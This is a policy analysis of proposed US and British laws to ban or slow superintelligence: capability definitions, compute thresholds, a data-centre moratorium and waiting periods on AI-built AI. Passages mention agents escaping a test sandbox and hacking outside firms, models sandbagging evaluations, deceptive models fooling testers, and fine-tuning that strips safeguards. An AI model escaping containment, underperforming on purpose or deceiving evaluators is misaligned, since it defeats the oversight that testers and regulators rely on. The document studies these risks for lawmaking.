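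The criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Suppose engineers tell their chief executive that the next model has a 10% chance of greatly accelerating AI research, and the chief executive goes ahead. If the model turns out to have that ability, a jury could well call the decision reckless, because 10% is a high risk of building a system that Congress considers a step towards catastrophe.

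Frontier developers would struggle to claim that they had not noticed the risk, because they publish forecasts of it. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic told prospective shareholders it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI progress by AI. Honest disclosures like this would become evidence for the prosecution. A company that wrote nothing down would be safer, unless someone testified about what its executives had discussed.

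The sponsors' summary compares the maximum sentence of 20 years with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The "corporate death penalty" presumably means dissolution. A dissolved company's assets normally go to creditors and then to shareholders, and the forbidden model may be one of an AI company's most valuable assets. According to the summary, the new federal agency would supervise the destruction of superintelligence, which addresses part of this problem. For lesser systems, the agency would supervise the "removal of dangerous capabilities", which is harder than deletion because engineers can suppress an ability without erasing it.

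### When the pause ends

The pause would start at once and cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. It would last until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules, according to Stan. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call reports that companies would also have to submit their plans before development and get final approval before releasing a model to the public.

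"Fully staffed" is an odd condition for ending a ban, because government departments nearly always have vacancies. A strict reading could keep the pause going for years after the department was able to do its work. A president who opposed AI could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, and Congress could prolong it by refusing to fund them. A president who favoured the industry could fill the posts quickly and approve weak rules, since "clear" rules need not be strict.

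The condition for ending the pause does not depend directly on safety. The department could be complete and its rules published before anyone knew how to control a more powerful model. The charters are supposed to address that problem afterwards. A drafter could instead name the rules and minimum staff the department needs, and require an official to certify publicly that both are in place. This would make it easier to tell when the pause ends, although the official could still certify too early or too late.

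### Whether the bill would outlaw today's AI

Schlangen's main argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A system is illegal if it displays even one precursor characteristic.
2. By the sponsors' own account, today's models display at least one.
3. The bill would therefore make today's frontier models illegal.

The wording that Schlangen reports strongly supports the rule that one trait is enough to make a system illegal. The best counterargument is that if every frontier model were illegal because of its traits, the department would have few advanced systems left to charter, and courts try not to read one part of a law in a way that makes another part pointless. Stan also describes self-modification in the sponsors' section-by-section summary as a warning sign to watch for, which sounds milder than a crime. But a judge can't easily read "no person may" as "the department shall watch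 for", and the department could still charter systems without the traits, or systems from which a developer had removed them. So one trait is probably still enough, although the parts of the bill then fit together badly.

The premise about today's models rests on a press release in which the sponsors said that current models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". This statement doesn't prove that any particular model can do these things, so a prosecutor would need evidence from the model itself.

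Such evidence exists for hacking. In July, OpenAI agents escaped a locked testing environment and broke into outside companies, which on any ordinary reading counts as circumventing restrictions and hacking into computers.

The evidence on automated research is strong, but the wording is more open to argument. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI was completing 26% of its internal AI research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier, according to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*. Schlangen thinks "automate" settles the matter because, unlike "accelerate", it needs no adverb. A defence lawyer would answer that 26% of the work is not "the process". If automating any part of it were enough, the ban would cover the simple scripts programmers have used for decades to test code. A court would probably want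 to avoid that result and treat partial automation under "greatly accelerate" instead.

"Greatly" has no number, but Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is an example of one that could be used. It is met if progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. If so, and if a court accepted a doubling as "great", the trait would cover at least Anthropic's current models.

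So the conclusion mostly holds, though only for frontier models. The Constitution forbids Congress from punishing people for acts that were legal at the time, so nobody would go to prison for training a model before the bill became law. But keeping the model or continuing to run it would be a new act. Unless the law gave them time to comply, companies would have to delete, alter or switch off their best models on the day it took effect.

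Schlangen also makes a weaker objection, that the bill punishes systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. Governments ban private possession of nerve gas without waiting for somebody to release it, and if the sponsors are right about superintelligence, waiting for harm would defeat the bill's purpose. The objection is stronger against the phrase "could lead to", because a model with a precursor trait may be two or three uncertain steps away from the danger.

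Sanders and Casar could reply that the breadth is intended. Their press release cited the abilities of today's models as a reason for the bill, and Roll Call reports that Casar highlighted the precursor ban at the launch. When an interviewer later asked how a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement would work, Casar pointed to this bill. Some people inside the industry also want a drastic law. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking personally, told the sponsors that existential catastrophe was the "most likely outcome" of the present path, Cappelletti reports. Someone who believes that will not much mind losing a few useful products to a ban.

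Other remarks by the sponsors suggest a smaller aim. Sanders called it irresponsible to let companies make their products "even more advanced", which is an argument for stopping at today's level. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he was enthusiastic about medical breakthroughs. To freeze progress, the sponsors could exempt existing models and apply the precursor ban only to new ones. If they do want existing models withdrawn, voters could hardly tell from the bill's title.

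The Alliance for Secure AI, a group that campaigns on AI risk, praised the sponsors but did not endorse the ban. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary to get this right". He did not specify in that statement which clauses to change. Steinhauser had earlier called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, so he may disagree with the sponsors partly over whether the US should act without China. Casar rejects waiting for such a deal, and the bill orders the new department to pursue international agreements while the domestic ban is in force.

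A more measured version of the precursor ban could require a company that finds a listed trait in a model to report the model, secure its weights and stop increasing its abilities until the department had examined it. Prison would be reserved for cases where a company hid the trait or ignored an order. The list would still serve as a warning without making every current frontier model illegal.

### Narrow systems and late discoveries

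A superhuman chess program is easy to classify. It beats everyone at only one task, so it isn't superintelligent under either definition, and it has none of the reported traits. A superhuman hacking program that can do nothing else is harder to classify. It falls far short of the intelligence definition and may or may not meet the takeover definition, but it clearly has a precursor trait. The precursor ban is useful here because such a program could do enormous damage with that one skill.

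Medicine is a harder case for the sponsors. A model that designs proteins for new drugs might also help somebody design a toxin, and so "uplift" the design of a biological weapon. Casar's medical breakthroughs could depend on such models. The bill would need to specify how much help counts, and compared with what. A library also helps a would-be poisoner a little, so a sensible test would measure how much further someone gets with the model than without it.

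The remaining hard case is a model whose ability appears only after release. In 2022 Kojima and colleagues found that adding "Let's think step by step" to each question raised an OpenAI model's score on one set of arithmetic problems from 17.7% to 78.7%. Customers could already use the model, and nobody had retrained it. If a similar trick revealed a forbidden trait six months after a company published a model's weights, the company would have developed and deployed an illegal system without knowing it. Its guilt would depend on whether it had ignored a serious risk at the time of release.

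Once a model was found to have the banned capability, everyone who kept a copy would knowingly possess an illegal system. A company that runs the model only on its own computers could shut it down the same day, but one that had published the weights could not recall them from the thousands of people who had downloaded them. For open-weight models, the ban can therefore be enforced effectively only before release, when there is the least evidence of what the model can do.

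### Proving what a model can do

One successful demonstration proves that a system has an ability, but a failed test may only mean that the testers used the wrong instructions, gave the model too few tools or stopped too early. In the arithmetic example, anyone who had tested the model without the extra sentence would have reported that it was bad at arithmetic.

Testers can also miss a capability by chance. If a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the probability of seeing no success in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If a model can break into a well-defended network once in every 1,000 attempts on average, testers who try 1,000 times have about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of seeing no success. An attacker who later makes a million attempts can expect about 1,000 successes.

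More testing reduces this kind of error, but it does not help if the test poorly represents the ability it is meant to measure. Testers cannot let a system try to disempower humanity, so they have to give it substitute tasks, such as hacking a practice network, and estimate from the results whether it could. Models can also behave differently in tests. Researchers have shown that a model can score badly on questions about dangerous subjects while scoring normally on others, which they call sandbagging. A system with the forbidden ability to deceive humans would be among the hardest to test for that ability, because it could deceive the testers.

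Testing may also fall behind development. The British government's AI Security Institute warns in its *Technical primer* that, as AI does more of the work of building AI, the resulting speed-ups "could outpace the ability to measure capabilities". A court might not agree on a method for testing one generation of models until those models were no longer in use.

In a criminal trial, all of this favours the defendant. The prosecution has to prove every element of the crime beyond reasonable doubt, including that the system had the ability. The recklessness standard doesn't remove that requirement, because recklessness concerns what the accused thought. A company that took a serious risk with a model whose abilities nobody could prove would be reckless but not guilty of the completed crime.

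Even after a positive test, the defence could argue that the government's experts had created the ability with their own scaffold, so the system they tested was not the one the company had built. The "easily be modified" wording would answer this if the scaffold was simple. Prosecutors would also benefit because a preserved copy of the weights, unlike most physical evidence, does not change. If experts demonstrated an ability in September, they could show that the same weights could have done the same thing in March, provided the necessary tools existed then.

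Prosecutors could avoid some of the difficulty by charging an attempt. The sponsors' summary includes penalties for anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the prohibitions. An attempt normally requires intent and a substantial step towards the crime, but not success. Some developers have said publicly that they want to build superintelligence, and Meta named a division after it. A company that stated this goal, bought the chips and started training might be guilty without proof of what its model could do. Its competitors would soon describe the same work as building a better assistant, which would make their intent harder to prove.

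The charter system shifts the burden of proof to the developer, who would have to satisfy the department before releasing a model. But if the developer had to prove that its model lacked every forbidden ability, no model could pass, for the same reason that prosecutors would struggle to prove the opposite. The department would have to accept some lesser standard, such as a fixed set of tests run by outsiders with full access and a minimum budget. Passing would show that competent people had looked hard and found nothing, which is about as much as testing can show.

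### The British bill and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Legislators in Britain and the United States have drafted other definitions that differ enough to change which systems the law covers. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, uses its definition to guide government testing.

| Wording | What a system must be able to do | Consequence |
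|---|---|---|
| S. 5493, intelligence definition | Exceed people in most domains or tasks | Permanent ban |
| S. 5493, takeover definition | Plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity | Permanent ban |
| S. 5493, precursor ban | Any one of six listed things | Ban |
| British bill | Seriously damage national security by displacing or circumventing human authorities | Ban |
| S. 2938 | Work alone for long periods, match or exceed people in most domains, and potentially change itself in ways that could escape human control | Government assessment |

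The British wording resembles the American takeover definition but is easier to meet, since a system could seriously damage one country's security without threatening humanity. It has the same problem of proof. It also fails to cover some disasters, because a terrorist could learn from a model how to make a pathogen and kill many people without the model itself displacing or circumventing any authority.

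ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes a plan to prohibit superintelligence but to "monitor and restrict" its precursors, which leaves more room for a graduated response than banning any system with one trait. Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, helped draft the bill. Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill. Pinsent Masons notes that such bills very rarely become law because Parliament gives them little time.

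S. 2938 has the narrowest definition of the three bills because a system must meet all of its conditions. It would exclude the superhuman hacking program, which is weak in most domains. It would also exclude a system that exceeded people at everything and worked alone for months but could not change itself. A brilliant model that only answered questions might still be covered, because the definition includes systems that developers can easily modify, and adding a scaffold might be enough.

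These gaps matter less in S. 2938 than they would in a ban, because the government would use the definition only to know what to look for. A company would pay at least $1 million for each day it violated the bill by deploying an advanced AI system, which the bill identifies by training compute, without complying with the testing programme, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. The programme would include classified tests, attempts to defeat a model's safeguards and assessments by outsiders. A prosecutor would have to prove only that the company had deployed the system without complying, which is easier than proving that the system was superintelligent.

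*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) defines superintelligence still more narrowly, as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". This describes the feared system well, but a criminal ban that used it would be nearly useless. A system that outclassed everyone at science, strategy and persuasion but was mediocre at one other task would be legal, and by the time it met the full definition, there might be no courts left to enforce the ban.

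## Drawing the line by size: compute, spending and data centres

Many drafters draw the line at size because prosecutors would struggle to prove what a model can do, while ordinary business records would show how many operations a developer's computers performed or how much power a data centre draws. Size is only a proxy for danger, as blood alcohol is for bad driving. A blood-alcohol limit doesn't perfectly separate good drivers from bad ones, but police can measure alcohol at the roadside.

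### Why drafters measure inputs

For most of the past decade, developers made models more capable largely by training them with more computation, so training compute was a rough guide to ability. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a yearly review of its definitions and sets criteria for them. A developer should be able to tell before training whether the law will apply, the answer should be simple to work out, and outsiders should be able to check it. Drafters also like compute thresholds because a count of operations meets these criteria fairly well, while a phrase such as "exceeds human cognitive ability" meets them badly.

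A revenue test exempts small companies, but on its own it would also exempt a start-up with $5 billion from investors and no customers. A test of research spending would cover such a company.

### Five thresholds

The EU AI Act's *Article 51* presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says these capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A developer can contest the presumption by showing that its model's capabilities don't justify it, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended other parts of the Act in July but did not change this threshold.

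New York's RAISE Act originally covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computation, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) reports. Legislators then copied California's definition of a covered model and, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, made the heavier duties depend on a developer's revenue. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

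S. 2938, the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill, was still in committee in March 2026, when Senator Marsha Blackburn became a cosponsor (Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026)). The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), lets the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, but Congress has to approve it. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June, is the company's proposal for legislation.

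| Text | Training compute | Money test | What crossing the line brings | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | None | Extra safety duties | Developers can contest the presumption; the Commission can add smaller models |
| SB 53 (California) | More than 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties only | Transparency and safety duties | The count includes later fine-tuning |
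| RAISE Act (New York), as amended | More than 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties only | Transparency and safety duties | Excludes firms that only use or host other firms' models |
| S. 2938 | More than 10²⁶ operations | None | Compulsory federal testing programme | A new definition needs a joint resolution of Congress |
| Anthropic | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | AI revenue above $500 million, or AI research spending above $1 billion a year | Testing, outside evaluation and disclosure | An agency reviews the criteria every year |

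The tenfold gap between the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and the American threshold of 10²⁶ makes a large practical difference. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) gives training-compute figures of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, 3.8 × 10²⁵ for Llama 3.1-405B and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5. All but DeepSeek-V3 exceed the European threshold, but none reaches the American one, not even GPT-5, which OpenAI released less than two months before California enacted SB 53.

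Where the line belongs depends on the consequences of crossing it. If California's line is too low, the developer of a harmless model has to write an unnecessary report, but under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, whose pause starts at 10²⁵, the same mistake makes that developer stop work.

People who want an international halt also disagree about how much computation to allow for training. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares treaty proposals that would forbid training above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference. Two of them also limit how fast a computing cluster may run. At the stricter speed limit, 10¹⁹ operations a second, a developer would need more than three years to reach that proposal's training limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, which would give inspectors time to notice.

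### SB 1047 and the dispute over size

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm and be able to shut the models down. In the veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, that smaller specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. Newsom also thought the bill was too broad because it applied strict standards even to a large model's basic functions.

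The point about small models is sound, but it supports adding a second test more than it supports leaving large models unregulated. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same 10²⁶ threshold. That isn't necessarily inconsistent, since SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish and report information, and a crude threshold does less harm when the duties are light. The legislature also accepted Newsom's point in the law's findings, which state that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

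SB 53's author also made concessions on size while the bill was in the legislature. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists changes that addressed opponents' concerns. One raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. Another removed the Attorney General's power to make adjustments by regulation, which made the threshold harder to change as the technology was accelerating.

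### What 10²⁶ operations will buy

A leading AI chip of 2023 could perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Suppose each one manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A training run at the American line then takes

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.

That is 289 days on 10,000 chips, or 29 days on 100,000. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $139 million, so a compute line of 10²⁶ and a cost line of $100 million cover roughly the same models. But they soon stop doing so. If the price fell to $1, the same run would cost $69 million and fall below the cost line, even though the model is the same.

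A compute threshold also loosens over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every *h* months, then after *t* months a developer needs 2^(−*t*/*h*) of the original amount. With a halving time of eight months, matching a model trained with 10²⁶ operations takes only 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations two years later.

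The training compute needed to reach a given capability probably halves in less than eight months. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimated that it falls about tenfold a year, or by half every 3.6 months. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found a 16- to 60-fold annual fall among models from 2023 to 2025, depending on how one averages the data. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a newer and much lower estimate of about 2.5-fold a year, but it mostly measures the computation needed to run a model, so the Epoch AI figure is better for a training threshold.

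| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Cost of a 10²⁶ model's ability after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Halving every eight months | 2.8 times | 1.25 × 10²⁵ |
| Tadepalli (mostly running, not training) | 2.5 times | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Epoch AI | 10 times | 10²⁴ |
| MIRI, lower figure | 16 times | 3.9 × 10²³ |
| MIRI, higher figure | 60 times | 2.8 × 10²² |

Based on the Epoch AI estimate, a training run that took 289 days on 10,000 chips would take about three days on the same chips two years later and cost $1.4 million, which a well-funded university department could afford.

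The exact rate is too uncertain to carry much weight. Researchers usually estimate it by fitting a line through models that reach the same test score with less and less computation. They often have only a handful of models, and developers may have trained some of them to do well on the tests. Epoch AI gives an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50 times a year. Over two years, that range would reduce the computation needed to anywhere from 2.5 × 10²⁵ down to 4 × 10²².

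Small developers may also gain less from new methods than large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run, from 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶, according to Epoch AI. If most improvements work like this, a company that stays far below the threshold misses much of the benefit, and thresholds last longer than the table suggests. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the conclusions about larger models rest on extrapolating to 10²³. The experiments also left out better training data, which Epoch AI thinks explains much of the progress.

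### How a capable model can stay below the line

A model can become more capable after training if it does more computation each time somebody uses it. It might write out pages of reasoning before it answers, or produce a hundred answers and pick the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) illustrates this with an ability that requires 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answers at once, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if it computes more when in use. The EU threshold does not count this extra computation, and neither did the 10²⁶ threshold in a US executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. S. 2938 defines "computing power" to include the resources used to "deploy, and run" models, but its threshold counts only the power used to train them.

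*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends also counting the computation used to run a model. A limit on total computation across all users would work badly, because the total mostly measures popularity. A homework helper with 100 million users would exceed any sensible limit, while a hacking agent that one company ran in secret might not. A limit on the computation used for a single task would match the danger better, but a developer that publishes a model's weights can't control how much computation other people use per task.

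A developer can avoid most of the training through distillation, which means training a small model to imitate the answers of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's abilities and took 3% of its training compute. At the same ratio, copying a model trained with 10²⁶ operations would take 3 × 10²⁴, which is below every threshold in the comparison of laws above. But DistilBERT was a small early language model, and a frontier model may not compress as well.

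A drafter could add the larger model's training compute to the smaller one's total. The EU guidelines do something similar when they decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. A compact version qualifies if the larger model behind it did, according to Technology's Legal Edge. This is harder to apply when the two models belong to different companies. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* points out that companies don't necessarily disclose their training compute or even track it exactly. A strict version of the rule could also cover almost everyone, since many models now learn partly from text that other models wrote.

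Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for it as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, that threshold is 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a typical fine-tuning run uses less than 10²⁴, so hardly anyone who fine-tunes will cross it. The original developer has no such allowance, because all its later training counts as part of the same model, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

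American texts handle this less clearly. SB 53 counts the computing power used for fine-tuning together with that used for the original training run, so a hobbyist's fine-tuned version of a published 10²⁶-operation model would seem to be a frontier model. The hobbyist probably isn't a "frontier developer", because that term covers only a person who has used, or intends to use, the necessary computing power. S. 2938 covers anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system but sets no numerical threshold for "substantially". New York exempts companies that only build applications on other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

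Exempting hobbyists is sensible if the law only requires reports. It is riskier in a ban, because a cheap fine-tuning run can remove safeguards the original developer trained into the model. A drafter could address this by forbidding the removal of safeguards, however much computation it takes.

Developers can also split a training run between sites. A law that counts the total for each model still covers a split run, although such a run may be harder to detect.

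A new model can fall below a compute threshold even when its developer isn't trying to avoid the law. According to an analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had focused on the later stages of training a smaller model. A threshold between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but not its successor. The same analysis forecast that GPT-6 would reverse the pattern, so training compute may still be a fair guide over several years, even when it misleads from one release to the next.

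### Thresholds as a first filter

The AI researcher Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Ansari accepts most of the criticism but would keep the thresholds to identify models that need a closer look. That seems right, because mistakes that would be unacceptable in a criminal prohibition are acceptable in a filter, provided that somebody examines the models it selects and can add ones it missed.

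The EU AI Act comes closest to this. A developer whose enormous model only predicts the weather can contest the presumption of systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ whose capabilities or impact are equivalent, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. A distilled hacking model could therefore come under the Act despite being small.

Designation brings back the official discretion that the numerical threshold was supposed to remove, but only for unusual models. A law with prison terms would need a notice requirement, so that a company committed an offence only if it kept developing or running the model after learning of the designation. Otherwise engineers could go to prison for work they did before an official designated the model.

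The Commission also has to know that the small model exists. Researchers at its Joint Research Centre have proposed treating a model's number of users as another sign of systemic risk (CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*). That might help with a chatbot that spreads bad medical advice, but not with a model that its developer never releases, which is the case that worries supporters of a halt most.

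### Which way the number should move

European governments and AI safety researchers disagree about which way compute thresholds should move. France and Germany pressed the European Commission to raise the 10²⁵ threshold so that local companies would bear less of the burden, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that a threshold must come down once developers can train catastrophically dangerous models below it.

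A compute threshold can be meant to mark the frontier or a fixed level of danger. To mark the frontier, it has to rise as training compute grows, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites growth of about 4.1 times a year for notable models. To mark a fixed level of danger, it has to fall as methods improve, because developers then need less compute to build an equally dangerous model. If nobody changes the threshold, it covers more and more ordinary models and misses more and more dangerous ones.

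Europe already faces the first of these problems. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the EU line within months, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. There is a reasonable case for raising the EU line, because EU law defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. But a law meant to halt dangerous development should lower its line, even though it would then cover more companies each year. *The Closing Window* accepts that lawmakers can't keep lowering the line forever. If one consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, enforcers could no longer control such models by controlling computation.

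The texts also differ in how quickly the threshold can be changed. The Commission can amend the EU number without a new law, and Article 51 requires it to do so when technical change makes that necessary. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. Under S. 2938, a joint resolution has to pass both houses and normally needs the president's signature, so changing the number is nearly as hard as passing a new law. If Congress takes six months to do this, the compute needed for a given ability will fall by about two-thirds in that time at the Epoch AI rate.

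Lowering the threshold automatically, by a formula written into the law, would avoid the delay but require an agreed rate. The published estimates are too far apart to supply one, so someone has to make a judgement each time. Anthropic proposes a yearly review by an agency, with safeguards against too much discretion, and concedes that a capability threshold may eventually have to supplement the compute figure.

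### The data centre moratorium

Sanders's Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act (S. 4214) is the bluntest way of limiting AI by size, because it stops data centre construction without measuring models or developers.

Its numerical test covers sites above 20 megawatts with dense server racks or liquid cooling. The U.S. Senate text counts connected or adjacent sites under common control as one, so a company can't escape the test by dividing a campus into small buildings. The 20-megawatt threshold is also plausible. If each chip draws two kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, a 20-megawatt site can run 10,000 chips, which could complete the 10²⁶ training run in the earlier example in 289 days.

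But the numerical test is not limited to AI, so it would also cover a large bank's computing centre, a supercomputer for climate research or a cloud company's storage for hospital records, if they used enough power and liquid cooling. The ban on upgrades could stop an operator from installing cooling that uses less electricity, although one of the bill's aims is to protect the environment.

The conditions for ending the moratorium have little to do with dangerous AI. Congress must first pass laws that ensure, among other things, that AI doesn't displace workers, that new data centres don't worsen climate change, that local communities can reject them, and that building them creates union jobs. Even if researchers learned to control superintelligence perfectly, a dispute over wages could keep the moratorium in place. The one condition that addresses safety requires federal approval of AI products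 before release, but it doesn't mention models that a company uses only internally, so Congress could meet every condition and still leave those models unchecked.

Because one Congress can't bind the next, a later Congress could repeal the moratorium with an ordinary law even if none of the conditions had been met. The conditions show voters what Sanders wants in exchange for more data centres, but they don't guarantee it.

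The moratorium leaves existing data centres running and does not restrict the development of better methods. Suppose that training compute would otherwise grow 4.1-fold a year, that methods improve tenfold a year, and that the moratorium stops all growth in compute at once. Progress, measured as the product of the two, would drop from 41-fold to tenfold a year, so a hundredfold gain would take two years instead of about 15 months. The delay would be longer if the best methods depend on ever larger runs, and shorter at first if companies moved existing computers from serving customers to training.

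Developers could also build abroad, which the bill's export controls are meant to prevent. The bill would ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for training or running AI at scale, to any country without laws comparable to those it demands from Congress. *Section by Section*, the sponsor's summary, describes the purpose as promoting global coordination on AI safety. But those laws also include rules on workers and the environment, so a country that had banned superintelligence outright might still be denied the hardware. The controls would take effect the day the bill became law, before the United States had passed those laws itself.

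## Limiting how fast AI may build AI

Under a data centre moratorium, developers can still search for better AI methods on their existing computers, and they increasingly use AI for this research. A newer approach regulates this research inside the company without banning any finished model. It has two main tools. A waiting period bars a developer from using a new model to help build the next one until a set time has passed. A research compute cap limits the share of a developer's computing power that may go to frontier AI research.

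### A short ban on recursive self-improvement

The simplest law of this kind would ban recursive self-improvement outright. Casar has suggested a short federal bill to do this. It would be separate from the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which already includes automating AI research among its precursor characteristics. California legislators introduced a package of bills on 7 December that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

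Suppose the short bill read, in full, "No person may use an AI system to develop a more capable AI system." It would be a crime for a programmer to let a model finish one line of a training program. Every frontier developer would already be breaking the law. Amodei points out that Anthropic and other companies have for years used models to speed up the arithmetic on their chips and to write code that filters training data.

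Adding "without human involvement" would make the ban too narrow, because a developer could pay somebody to click "approve" at each step. Changing the phrase to "without meaningful human involvement" would make the ban vague. If agents propose 500 experiments overnight and a researcher spends ten minutes the next morning choosing 40 of them, a court could decide either way on whether the researcher's involvement was meaningful.

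Amodei uses "full RSI" for the extreme case, in which models build their successors with no human intervention or understanding. He thinks AI can't do this yet and that no company should let it. But in August, AI was already doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level supervision. A ban has to define how much automation is too much. A waiting period avoids this problem because it lets a developer automate as much research as it likes, as long as it doesn't use its newest model.

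### Amodei's principles and the waiting period

Amodei's November essay proposed five principles for legislation:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use.
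3. Evaluators with roughly the access of employees would work inside each company.
4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
5. Developers could not train or deploy models beyond certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match.

The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, as Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes.

The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. During that time, a developer could not use a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to make future frontier models more capable. This would give outside testers and the developer's own staff time to find flaws in the model before the developer used it to design the next one.

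"Significantly greater" needs a baseline. On a hypothetical scale of ability, twelve successive upgrades of 6% each would double a model's score, though a developer could plausibly call each one insignificant. A drafter could prevent this by setting the baseline as the last model that completed a waiting period, instead of the upgrade just before the new one.

Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter wait. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for capabilities research. According to Parekh, staff may still use the model for safety and security work during that time. Amodei describes the measure as an experiment.

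Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

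The AI Futures Project estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait, kept up throughout, would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. These are medians of very wide distributions. The figures for the longer wait are also based on the generous assumptions that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

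In both cases, the rule delays fully automated research by about the length of one waiting period, even though many models would be subject to one before that point. This is probably because research by people and older models continues during each waiting period.

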